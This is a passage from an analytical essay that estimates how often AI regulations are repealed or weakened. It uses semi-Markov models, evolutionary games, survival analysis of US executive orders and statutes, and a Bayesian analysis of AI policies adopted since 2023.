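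A semi-Markov chain answers this part of the objection. It lets the hazard of leaving a regime depend on the time already spent there. One common choice is the Weibull distribution, in which the waiting time is s × (−ln u)^(1/k). The shape k determines whether the hazard falls with age (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1), and s sets the time scale. The three hypothetical cases below all have an average strict spell of four years:

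| Repeal hazard as the law ages | k | s (years) | Chance of repeal in year one | Chance of repeal in year five, if the law has survived four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.5 | 2.00 | 51% | 15% |
| Constant | 1 | 4.00 | 22% | 22% |
| Rises | 2 | 4.51 | 5% | 36% |

The long-run share of time spent under strict rules is the same in all three cases, because it depends only on the average lengths of the strict and lax spells, but forecasts for the next few years differ greatly. The law's age at the start also matters, so a run that begins with a three-year-old law should draw the law's remaining lifetime given that it has already survived three years.

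Other kinds of memory need other extensions. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, so the model needs a random draw on that date to decide whether the law continues. If a past repeal leaves lasting effects, the modeller can include that history in the definition of the regime, because any process becomes a Markov chain once its state includes enough history. Hamilton does this by splitting two regimes into four, so that an expansion following a recession is a different state from an expansion following an expansion.

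The objection can therefore be answered mathematically, but k is hard to estimate in practice, because a country that has repealed its AI rules once provides almost no information about it. A sensible compromise is to use constant rates as the baseline and rerun the model with k at 0.5 and 2. If the conclusion changes, the modeller should report all three results, because there may be no good evidence for choosing between them.

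### Evolutionary games of AI regulation

So far the rates have come from outside the model. With evolutionary game theory, modelers can instead derive switches from the incentives of regulators and companies. In these games, players in a population tend to copy strategies that earn higher payoffs. Occasionally a player tries a different strategy at random, which is called a mutation.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an early model of companies racing to build a dominant AI system. Companies can follow safety precautions, ignore them, or start safely and then copy their rival. Ignoring precautions makes a company faster but exposes it to the risk of a disaster. If unsafe companies are 1.5 times faster and the race is short, unsafe development spreads whenever the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, even though companies would do better if all of them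 were safe. Companies can change their behaviour in this model, but governance can't change, because regulation is a fixed probability that unsafe work is found out.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) later added regulators as players. In its model, private regulators choose whether to pay for high-quality inspections, and companies see that choice before deciding how safe to be. A government that pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies can undermine its own policy, because companies behave well when inspections are good, so good inspectors catch few offenders and earn few rewards. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

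*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds users and media commentators to developers and regulators, making four populations. Each population has two strategies. Regulators, for example, either pay for effective enforcement or do not, which corresponds roughly to strict and lax governance. When commentators can accurately investigate developers, regulators have little reason to pay for enforcement and tend to stop. When commentators investigate the regulators instead, they reinforce the need for effective enforcement. Governance can loosen in this model without a repeal, because commentators have taken over part of the regulators' work.

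The game becomes a Markov chain when mutations are very rare. A new strategy then either dies out or spreads to its whole population before the next mutation appears, so everyone in a population almost always plays the same strategy. Four populations with two strategies each give 2⁴ = 16 possible states. The probability of moving between two states that differ in one population's strategy is the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over, divided by four because the mutation could occur in any population. If players copied each other regardless of payoffs, the chance of a takeover in a population of 100 would be 1%. The chain's stationary distribution gives the average share of time spent in each state, and adding up the shares for states with effective enforcement gives a long-run strict share.

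That share does not give a repeal rate, because the model measures time in mutations and acts of imitation instead of years. Suppose each mutation has a 2% chance of turning strict regulators lax and a 1% chance of turning lax ones strict. The long-run strict share is then one-third however often mutations occur, since it depends only on the ratio of a to r. With one mutation a year, the repeal rate is about 0.02 per year and a strict spell lasts 50 years on average. With one a week, the rate is about 1 per year and a strict spell lasts about a year.

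Another obstacle is that the payoffs are not estimates for any country. Balabanova and colleagues turn to theory because clear and abundant data on the effects of different regulatory mechanisms do not yet exist. A population of 100 regulators that copy one another is also a poor model of a single national legislature. The games are more useful as a guide to what the rates should depend on, such as the cost of enforcement or the quality of press coverage. A modeller willing to trust the ratio from a game could combine it with one rate estimated from historical data. With a strict share of one-third, for instance, a repeal rate of 0.25 a year would imply an enactment rate of 0.125 a year.

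## How are repeal rates estimated from past laws and programmes?

The repeal rate in a regime-switching model should reflect how long real policies have lasted. Political scientists study this with survival analysis, and their results depend heavily on which policies they follow and what they count as an ending. Formal repeal seems to be rare. The US data imply average rates of under 3% a year, compared with the hypothetical 25% in the two-regime example.

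### Survival curves and policies still in force

A survival curve, S(t), gives the share of policies that last at least t years. The curve is hard to draw because many policies are usually still in force when a study ends, so their full lifetimes are unknown. Statisticians call these observations censored. *Are New Parties Shut Out of the UK House of Commons?* (2026) has the same problem. It measures how many general elections fifty political parties lasted in Parliament, and fifteen of them still held seats after the 2024 election.

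The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each censored policy for as long as the researcher could observe it. At each age when a repeal occurs, it calculates the share of policies still under observation that survive. It then multiplies these shares together. Suppose a researcher follows ten laws. Governments repeal three of them, at ages two, four and six. The other seven are still in force when the study ends, one at age three, two at age five and four at age eight.

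| Age (years) | Laws under observation | Repeals | Share surviving this age | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 63% |

Counting three repeals among ten laws would give a survival estimate of 70%, which is too high because three of the laws left the study before age six. Dropping all the censored laws would lower the estimate to zero.

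If the repeal rate is constant, a researcher can estimate it more simply by dividing the number of repeals by the total number of years the laws were observed in force. The ten laws add up to 57 years, so the rate is 3 ÷ 57, or 5.3% a year. With only three repeals, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 15%. The upper limit is about 14 times the lower one, and following more laws would reduce that ratio only if it yielded more repeals.

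The party study also notes that a party with no seats may win some later, so its apparent end can be temporary. Repealed laws can come back too. For a reversible model, the researcher should therefore record each period when a law is in force separately, and estimate the enactment rate from the time between these periods.

### Cox regression

Researchers often want to know why some policies last longer than others. Cox regression compares them with the formula

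h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at age t, and x is a feature of the policy or its circumstances. For example, x could be 1 if an opposing party has taken power and 0 if not. If β is 0.7, a change of party roughly doubles the hazard at every age. The method can estimate β without assuming how the baseline hazard changes with age.

A modeller can't calculate a repeal rate from β alone. A hazard that doubles could rise from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 20%. A study that reports only ratios gives the factor by which the repeal rate should change after an election, but not the starting rate.

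The ratios can also be sensitive to the choice of control variables. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to US executive orders from 1937 to 2013. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, extended the data and corrected errors, including 65 orders listed as revoked by the wrong president. With the corrected data, they found that the estimated effects of party control could be positive, negative or insignificant, depending on the control variables. The results for policy disagreement between presidents were the most robust.

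Lowande and Poznansky suspect that part of the trouble is that revocations are not independent. In 1986 a single order by President Reagan revoked more than 360 earlier ones, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. Changes of president produce smaller clusters. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. These 45 revocations followed only three changes of president, so they provide much less information than 45 independent revocations would.

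Repeals of statutes cluster as well. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) find that they spike when the majority party in Congress is united and when it has returned to power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did in 1994. A constant yearly rate smooths out these spikes, so it estimates the average over decades better than the rate in the two years after an election.

### Which endings count?

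Haselswerdt (2014), in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*, notes that after a federal programme is enacted, Congress may repeal, amend, underfund or defund it, or expand it beyond what its creators planned. The governance variable should track the constraints that bind in practice, so the repeal rate has to cover every way those constraints can end, including when enforcement stops.

A rule can end in several ways, which statisticians call competing risks. Suppose a hypothetical strict rule faces three constant hazards: 2% a year for formal repeal, 5% for an amendment that removes its main requirements and 3% for an end to enforcement. The rate of moving from strict to lax is their sum, 10% a year, so 63% of such rules end within ten years. Formal repeal accounts for a fifth of the endings, so the chance that a rule ends by repeal within ten years is about 13%. A Kaplan–Meier estimate that treated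 the other endings as censored would give 18%, which is the chance of repeal if nothing else could end the rule.

Censoring the other endings is still a reasonable way to estimate the 2% hazard itself if those endings are unrelated to repeal. They probably are related, since a government that stops enforcing a rule may also want to repeal it. Expiry needs to be treated separately because its date is known.

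Amendments are hard to classify because they can either strengthen or weaken a law. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, study how long major US laws keep their original form before Congress amends them. Their results show which laws are stable, but a modeller who used the amendment rate as a repeal rate would count amendments that strengthen a law as repeals.

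Definitions of repeal also vary. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa counts a law as repealed if Congress repeals at least one of its major provisions, according to Good Authority. This gives a higher rate than counting only laws repealed in full. For executive orders, Lowande and Poznansky note that presidents use "revoked", "superseded" and "nullified" almost interchangeably, and they follow Thrower in analysing formal revocations.

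A formal revocation may change nothing. The White House described the orders that Reagan revoked in 1986 as obsolete or inactive. In 2017 Trump revoked an Obama order that had restricted the supply of surplus military equipment to police forces, but supply did not change in practice. The military had already scrapped much of the equipment that Obama recalled. Counts of formal revocations therefore include some that did not loosen policy, and they miss cases where policy loosened without a formal revocation.

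Automated coding may eventually make it easier to track weakening as well as repeal. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) tests whether language models can tell if a later policy document reverses, expands or restricts an earlier one. In 99% of the reversals, the decisive language appears in the first 1,500 characters of the later document. But the later document cites the earlier one by its exact title in only 19% of related pairs, so a title search would miss most of the links. The project also scores how binding each document's obligations are. This could help detect weakening, although the score alone can't show whether two documents concern the same policy.

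### From findings to yearly rates

If P is the chance that a policy ends within t years, the constant yearly rate that would produce it is

r = −ln(1 − P) ÷ t

The most direct figures are for executive orders. In Lowande and Poznansky's data, which cover orders from 1937 to January 2021, the average non-ceremonial order has an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. Over four years, that is a rate of −ln(0.89) ÷ 4, or 2.9% a year. An opposing party's victory raises the chance by about 4.5 percentage points. Adding this to the 11% gives 15.5%, or 4.2% a year, which is slightly too high because the 11% already includes some changes of party.

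The rate is much lower over the orders' whole lives. Presidents had revoked roughly 1,600 of about 6,500 orders by January 2021. The orders had been open to revocation for between almost no time and 84 years. If presidents had issued them evenly over that period, a constant annual revocation rate r would leave a share of (1 − exp(−84r)) ÷ (84r) in force. The actual share is about 75%, which gives an r of 0.7% a year. The true average is probably lower, because Franklin Roosevelt issued about 30% of the orders and these have had the longest time to be revoked. Treating the orders that Reagan revoked in 1986 as still in force would reduce the estimate to 0.5%.

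Repeal rates for statutes are hard to estimate because they require a count of the laws that could have been repealed. Ragusa and Birkhead's *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* catalogues 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or 0.65 a year for Congress as a whole, but a modeller needs the rate for a single law. If an average of 200 major laws were in force, each would face a repeal rate of about 0.33% a year. With 500, it would be 0.13%. Both totals are hypothetical, and the result depends on how many laws count as major. The number of repeal attempts is no substitute, since Congress held more than fifty votes on repealing the Affordable Care Act between 2013 and 2016 and the act survived.

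Spending programmes can be restructured or cut as well as ended. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) find that terminations and restructurings of US federal programmes are common and that funding changes significantly. They argue that Congress is most likely to end, transform or cut a programme when its partisan make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that created the programme. A modeller would need a separate rate for each outcome, because a restructured programme may be as strong as before and a cut may weaken a programme only a little.

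Ballot measures allow the cleanest research design. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that US states put to close referendums after 1900, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He compared measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed, because the two groups should otherwise be similar. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that failed, many of which had become law in later attempts.

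If the 80% of policies still in place had lasted without interruption, the repeal rate would be −ln(0.8) ÷ 100, or 0.22% a year. But some of those policies may have ended and returned, which the two-regime formulas allow for. The gap between the groups shrinks by a factor of exp(−(a + r)t), so a gap of 40 percentage points after 100 years means that a + r is 0.92% a year. The share of failed measures in place, 40%, equals the long-run share multiplied by 1 − 0.4, so the long-run share is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds. So a is 0.61% a year and r is 0.31%.

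| Type of policy | Evidence | Yearly repeal rate | Chance of repeal within ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major US statute | 89 repeals in 136 years (*Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*), with a hypothetical 200 to 500 laws in force | 0.1–0.3% | 1–3% |
| US executive order, next presidential term | 11% revoked (Lowande and Poznansky) | 2.9% | 25% |
| US executive order, whole life | About 1,600 of 6,500 revoked (Lowande and Poznansky) | 0.7% | 7% |
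| US spending programme | Terminations and restructurings commonplace (Berry and colleagues) | Needs separate rates for termination, restructuring and cuts | – |
| US state ballot measure | 80% of narrow passes and 40% of narrow failures in place after a century (Freitas-Groff) | 0.3% | 3% |

These rates count only formal endings, and each assumes a constant hazard over the period its evidence covers. The two rows for executive orders show how poor that assumption can be.

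### Why measured rates fall with age

A pooled repeal rate can fall as policies get older even if no individual policy becomes harder to repeal. Suppose half of all new policies are fragile, with a constant repeal rate of 25% a year, and half are durable, with a constant rate of 1%. Governments repeal the fragile policies faster, so durable ones make up a growing share of those that remain.

| Age (years) | Fragile share of surviving policies | Pooled repeal rate |
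|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 13.0% a year |
| 5 | 23% | 6.6% a year |
| 10 | 8% | 3.0% a year |
| 20 | 1% | 1.2% a year |

The pooled repeal rate is the average of the individual rates of the policies still in force. At any moment it falls at a speed equal to the variance of those rates, so it stays constant only if they are all the same.

Applying an average repeal rate for policies of all ages to a new rule can mislead. A researcher who followed these policies for twenty years would find an average rate of 5.3% a year. That implies a 23% chance that a new policy ends within five years, but the correct figure is 38%. Over twenty years, the average overstates the chance, giving 65% instead of 59%. The short-run error matters more for a ten-year model of AI governance because AI rules are new. A modeller can avoid this error by drawing each rule's repeal rate at the start of a run, using a high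 rate in half the runs and a low one in the rest.

Real policies seem to differ this much. The Mexico City policy denies US aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions. Reagan introduced it in 1984, Clinton ended it, George W. Bush restored it, Obama ended it again, Trump restored it and Biden ended it in 2021. It was in force for about 21 years and ended three times, a repeal rate of 14% a year. This is about twenty times the whole-life average for executive orders, although the reversals came when the presidency changed party, not at random dates.

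The effect of ballot measures also fades more slowly over time. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of a referendum's effect at about 50 years, so the gap between passed and failed measures shrinks by about 1.4% a year over the first half-century. For 40% of the gap to remain after a century, it has to shrink by only about 0.4% a year over the second half-century. But we can't tell from lifetimes alone whether the fragile policies were repealed first or every policy became more secure with age. To tell, we would need information that predicts which policies are fragile, or cases where the same policy was in force more than once.

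Mixed fragility can't explain a rising repeal rate, because a mixture of constant rates never produces one. In Ragusa's data on landmark laws from 1951 to 2006, the repeal rate rises at first, peaks after about five two-year Congresses and then falls steadily, according to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010). At least some laws must therefore become easier to repeal during their first decade, perhaps because their supporters lose office. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* reports that repeals become more likely as voters remove the coalition that passed the law. A modeller of statutes could start with a low repeal rate and let it rise over ten years, which is the horizon of the two-regime example.

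### Do these rates carry over to AI rules?

The best argument for applying past repeal rates to AI rules is that persistence varies little between subjects. Freitas-Groff finds similar patterns across policy topics and political orientations, and in smaller samples of US legislation and foreign referendums. If policies on taxes, schools and animal welfare persist at similar rates, AI rules might too. But he has few observations on any single topic and can't rule out that some areas differ.

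Repeal rates may be higher for AI policies because AI attracts so much political attention. In Freitas-Groff's data, policies were less likely to last if they drew more news coverage before the vote or were likely to attract more interest afterwards. The effect was not large, but few of those policies are likely to have drawn as much political attention as AI does now. Maltzman and Shipan also argue that Congress is more likely to change complex laws, because their effects are uncertain when they pass. This probably applies to AI rules, since the technology changes every few months.

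Taxes and spending are a poor source for the rate of outright repeal, because budgets give legislators regular occasions to change them and the amounts are easy to adjust. Freitas-Groff finds that failed tax measures often pass later in a weaker form. Data on taxes and spending may be more useful for estimating how often governments weaken AI rules, since a compute threshold is also a number that legislators can adjust. Spending data also matter for enforcement, because an agency that loses its budget can't inspect data centres.

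Technological change may also make an AI rule obsolete long before it is repealed. Developers might find a way around a compute threshold within a few years, whereas a state ballot measure can stay relevant for a century. Historical repeal rates don't measure this, because an obsolete rule can remain law indefinitely. Freitas-Groff suggests that obsolescence may limit the effects of some policies more than repeal does.

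The historical rates are therefore best used as a lower bound for AI rules, with separate values for statutes and executive orders and a higher rate after a change of party. Even after an opposing party wins the presidency, the average executive order has a repeal rate of only about 4% a year, far below the example's hypothetical 25%. To justify 25%, a modeller would have to show that AI rules are unusually fragile, as the Mexico City policy is, or that most of them end without a formal repeal.

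## What repeal rates do AI policies since 2023 suggest?

Governments have ended three of the nine AI policies in the record below, which implies a repeal rate of about 0.27 a year. That is close to the hypothetical 0.25 in the two-regime example and about nine times the average rate for US executive orders. But the estimate rests on only three endings, two of which followed the same election, and a record of well-known cases probably overrepresents reversals.

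### The record

The record covers official rules that were in force, or adopted but not yet in force, at some point since January 2023. It also includes one company's pledge, which the estimates below exclude unless otherwise stated.

| Policy | Adopted | Latest change | Type of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip-export controls on China | October 2022 | Tightened November 2026 | None |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | Revoked |
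| Colorado AI Act | 17 May 2024 | 14 May 2026 | Repealed and replaced before it took effect |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | June 2024 | July 2026 | Postponed before they took effect |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | June 2024 | Took effect August 2025 | None |
| US AI diffusion rule | 13 January 2025 | 13 May 2025 and 19 November 2026 | Enforcement dropped, then mostly rescinded |
| California S.B. 53 | September 2025 | Took effect January 2026 | None |
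| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Due to take effect January 2027 | None |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | By June 2026 | – | None |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | February 2026 | Dropped by the company |

The count follows each surviving rule to the last date a source confirms it. That date is November 2026 for the chip controls and the end of June 2026 for the three state laws and the EU's general-purpose duties. The June date is where the comparison in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) stops. Illinois had only just approved its law by then, so that law adds almost nothing to the count.

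The record excludes failed proposals because they never became law and so could not be repealed. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024. In March 2026, the US Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Both would matter for an estimate of the enactment rate.

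The surviving state laws are fairly mild. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California and New York mainly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Strict rules may therefore have a higher repeal rate than mild ones, but the mild laws are too recent to confirm this.

### What counts as a reversal?

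The diffusion rule required licences for exporting advanced AI chips and the most advanced models' weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's output. It took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS also promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it.

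The formal rescission took another 18 months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year after BIS stopped enforcing it. BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A researcher could therefore say the rule lasted four months, until enforcement stopped, or 22 months, until most of it was removed. A researcher could also count its life as zero, because BIS stopped enforcing it before companies reached the main compliance date.

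If the governance variable tracks constraints that bind in practice, the last answer seems right. But leaving out every rule that a government abandons before it takes effect would remove the most fragile rules from the data, and would also exclude Colorado's act. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) notes that the act's start date moved from February to June 2026 and that the state's attorney general then said he would not enforce it that summer. A federal court had already blocked enforcement on 27 April, after Elon Musk's xAI challenged the act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026).

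A better solution is to give the model a third regime, "pending", for rules that legislators have adopted but companies need not yet follow. A pending rule can move to strict or back to lax, each at its own rate. Five policies in the record have reached or come close to the end of a waiting period. Two of them took effect, governments abandoned two, and the EU postponed one. A model that went straight from adoption to strict governance would leave out this stage, where AI rules seem particularly vulnerable.

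The EU case is harder to classify. The high-risk duties cover AI used in areas such as hiring and credit, and the first of them were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties had not yet taken effect, so in a two-regime model the postponement lengthens a lax spell and does not count as a repeal. In a model with a pending regime, it lowers the rate of moving from pending to strict. A researcher measuring how often governments retreat from their plans should count the postponement, along with Colorado's earlier delay.

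Replacements can also loosen one constraint and tighten another. Colorado's new law drops the old act's concept of algorithmic discrimination and relies on notices and disclosure, but it no longer exempts small businesses that use the systems it covers, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that consumers get new rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. In a model with a stringency index, the index would fall, but not to zero. In a model with two regimes, the researcher has to assign the new law to one of them. In the record, the change counts as a repeal because it removes the act's central duties.

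The November 2026 chip rule raises the same problem. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule ended the control on exporting model weights. But the rule also created a licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A model should treat the rule as a loosening if it tracks how widely model weights spread, and as a tightening if it tracks Chinese access to compute.

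Even the ban's start date is disputed. BIS maintains that its October 2023 rule had always prohibited such remote access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), but many companies had assumed the rule allowed it. For a model of behaviour, the relevant date is when companies began to act as if the ban existed.

The older controls on China are the clearest case of a policy that keeps getting stricter. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes new restrictions that followed rules from December 2024 and January 2025. The controls are recorded as one unbroken strict spell, which could hide some loosening because officials can allow more chip exports by granting more licences without changing the rule.

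### A Bayesian estimate

With so few repeals, the uncertainty in the repeal rate r matters more than the average. A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the researcher's beliefs about r before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. If r is constant and endings are independent, the probability of seeing n endings in T policy-years (a policy-year is one policy observed for one year) is proportional to rⁿ × exp(−rT).

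The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice when the researcher wants the data to do most of the work. For a rate, it is proportional to 1/√r. Multiplying the two expressions gives

posterior ∝ r^(n − ½) × exp(−rT)

This is a gamma distribution with a mean of (n + ½) ÷ T. In effect, the prior adds half an ending to the count, so the estimated rate is above zero even when the record contains no repeals.

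With hypothetical counts of two repeals in ten policy-years, the posterior mean of the repeal rate r is 2.5 ÷ 10, or 0.25 a year, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.64. A rule lasts four years with probability exp(−4r), which is between about 8% and 85% over that interval. Averaging exp(−4r) over the whole posterior gives (10 ÷ 14)^2.5, or 43%. Using only the mean rate gives 37%, which is too low because it leaves out the possibility that the true rate is very low. A Monte Carlo model accounts for this uncertainty if each run draws its own r from the posterior.

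The record's own counts depend on the coding:

| Coding | Endings | Policy-years | Mean rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rules companies had to follow; formal repeals | 1 | 6.5 | 0.23 | 0.02–0.72 |
| All rules legally in effect; formal repeals | 2 | 8.4 | 0.30 | 0.05–0.77 |
| All adopted rules; repeals, replacements and ends of enforcement | 3 | 12.9 | 0.27 | 0.07–0.62 |
| The same, plus the EU postponement | 4 | 12.9 | 0.35 | 0.10–0.74 |

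The first row excludes the diffusion rule, and the second counts it until its formal rescission in 2026. The last two rows measure time from adoption and treat the diffusion rule as ending in May 2025. The fourth row still counts Colorado's act as ending once, at its repeal. Using the earlier delay as the end date would reduce the total by less than a year.

The mean rate changes little because stricter definitions remove policy-years as well as endings. The third coding is the most useful for a two-regime model that starts strict rules at adoption. Under this coding, a new rule has an 8% to 77% chance of lasting four years, with an average of 39%. The China controls account for 3.9 of that coding's 12.9 policy-years, and without them the mean rate would be 0.39.

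Company commitments need a separate rate, since a company can change its policy without a vote. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge lasted about two and a half years. Adding it to the third coding would raise the mean only from 0.27 to 0.29, but one company's pledge is weak evidence about other companies. Company policy can also tighten suddenly, as it did with the training pauses that followed incidents in 2026.

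The same method gives an enactment rate, but from even less data. The gap between the diffusion rule and its replacement lasted 18 months. Executive Order 14110 still had no mandatory successor by June 2026, when the White House set up what CSIS describes as a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models. One enactment in about three lax policy-years gives a mean rate of 0.5 a year, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.6. That interval implies an average wait for new rules of between about seven months and more than 25 years.

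### One election, several repeals

These intervals are too narrow because they assume that endings are independent. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which ended 78 executive actions, most of them unrelated to AI. His administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule less than four months later. As with the clusters of revoked executive orders, these two endings provide less information than two independent ones would.

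A rough correction divides both the endings and the policy-years by the cluster size averaged over endings. In the third coding, two endings form one cluster and Colorado's stands alone, so the divisor is (2 + 2 + 1) ÷ 3, or 1.67. This leaves the equivalent of 1.8 endings in 7.7 policy-years and widens the 95% interval from 0.07–0.62 to 0.04–0.79.

Colorado's ending may not be independent of the other two either. The US Department of Justice intervened on xAI's side in the lawsuit, according to McDermott, and Lowenstein Sandler cites a Trump executive order against state AI laws as a further complication. If all three endings count as one cluster, the record amounts to one ending in 4.3 policy-years, and the interval runs from 0.03 to 1.1.

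Colorado's experience suggests that rules can also be repealed without a change of government. Jared Polis was governor both when the state adopted the act and when it repealed it. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the replacement, told CBS News (2026) that the original law was "pretty aggressive". Business opposition and doubts about how the law would work probably contributed, along with pressure from Washington.

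In a model with several rules, it is best to simulate the common cause of their repeal. Suppose each of three rules has a 20% chance of ending in the year after an election. If the rules end independently, all three disappear in 0.8% of runs. If instead a hostile government has a 20% chance of winning and always repeals all three, they all disappear in 20% of runs. The average number of repeals is the same in both cases, but only in the second is losing all three rules likely enough to plan for.

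The effect of an election can also last for more than a year. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Trump replaced a Biden-era directive on AI and national security in June 2026, 17 months after taking office. A model that raised the repeal rate only for a new government's first year would miss that change. The directive is not among the nine policies in the record, which suggests that a hand-made list can easily leave out policies that ended as well as policies that survived.

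### Finding the rules that nobody repealed

The record's most serious weakness is probably how it selects its cases, because reversals make news and rules that stay in place for years attract little attention. If the record had missed, say, twenty comparable rules that each stood for two years, adding those 40 policy-years would lower the mean in the third coding from 0.27 to 0.07. The estimate therefore depends strongly on how complete the list is.

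*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes a dataset that could help to provide one. AGORA collects the text of laws, regulations and standards that directly address AI. Annotators decide which of 77 codes apply to each document. The codes cover the risks and harms the document addresses, its governance strategies, its incentives for compliance and the sectors it affects. A researcher could use them to separate rules that constrain developers from those that only fund research or create committees.

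In July 2024 the archive had 168 fully annotated documents, of which 140 were US federal laws or regulations, or parts of them. Another 278 were in preparation. Arnold and colleagues report that the archive covered all AI-related federal laws and regulations enacted from 2020 to 2023. A researcher could follow all of these over time and look for repeals, rather than starting with famous failures.

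The paper describes collecting titles, introduction dates and texts, but not coding when or how a rule stopped binding. A survival analysis would also need the dates of adoption, first compliance, postponement, suspension and repeal, along with the type of ending and any replacement. Some of that information would be hard to find. AGORA covers only written documents, so it would miss an agency that quietly stopped enforcing a rule. It also leaves out older general laws, such as civil rights statutes, even when they apply to AI.

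The archive divides large laws, such as annual defence acts, into separate entries. This makes sense for classifying their contents but would distort a repeal rate. If one repealed act contained ten AI provisions, the data would show ten repeals from one vote. Counting the act once or treating its provisions as a cluster would account for this.

Researchers would also need to check how consistently people judge policy endings. To test AGORA's existing codes, two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents. Their agreement was generally substantial, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it fell to 0.43 for the least reliable code. The same test would show whether researchers can agree on cases like Colorado's replacement or the EU's postponement.

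### Are the rates too uncertain to use?

The interval from 0.04 to 0.79 per year is arguably too wide to count as an estimate. A strict regime lasts 25 years on average at the lower end and about 15 months at the upper end. Putting a probability distribution over that range may make a forecast look more precise than it is, particularly because the next few years of AI policy could differ greatly from the last few.

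Decision-making under deep uncertainty is an alternative that doesn't require the analyst to judge which repeal rate is most likely. The analyst runs the model across a wide range of repeal rates, finds the conditions in which each policy does badly, and looks for one that performs acceptably across most of the range. The policy can also change as new evidence arrives.

A hypothetical choice between two laws illustrates the method. The strict law lowers the catastrophe hazard to 1% a year, as in the two-regime example, but once a government repeals it the hazard is 5% for the rest of the decade. A milder law gives a hazard of 3% a year, and no government ever repeals it. The milder law leads to a 26% probability of catastrophe over ten years. Under the strict law, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is

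S = exp(−10(r + 0.01)) + r × exp(−0.5) × [1 − exp(−10(r − 0.04))] ÷ (r − 0.04)

The first term covers runs in which the strict law survives the decade, and the second covers runs in which a government repeals it. The probability of catastrophe, 1 − S, is 9.5% if repeal never happens, 18% at a repeal rate of 0.07 and 35% at 0.62. The strict law is safer than the milder one at repeal rates below about 0.17 and less safe at higher rates.

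This threshold is more informative than a single forecast, and the analyst can find it without data on repeals. But legislators' choice of law still depends on whether they think the repeal rate is above or below 0.17. The posterior from the third coding gives a 27% chance that the rate is below 0.17, which favours the milder law.

The answer changes if the researcher starts from historical experience instead of the Jeffreys prior. With a prior equivalent to having seen one repeal in 33 policy-years, close to the 3% rate for executive orders, the same AI record gives a mean repeal rate of 0.09, and the chance that the rate is below 0.17 rises to 96%. The choice between the laws then depends mostly on whether AI rules resemble older policies. Nine policies cannot settle this, as the critics say, so a modeller should report both results.

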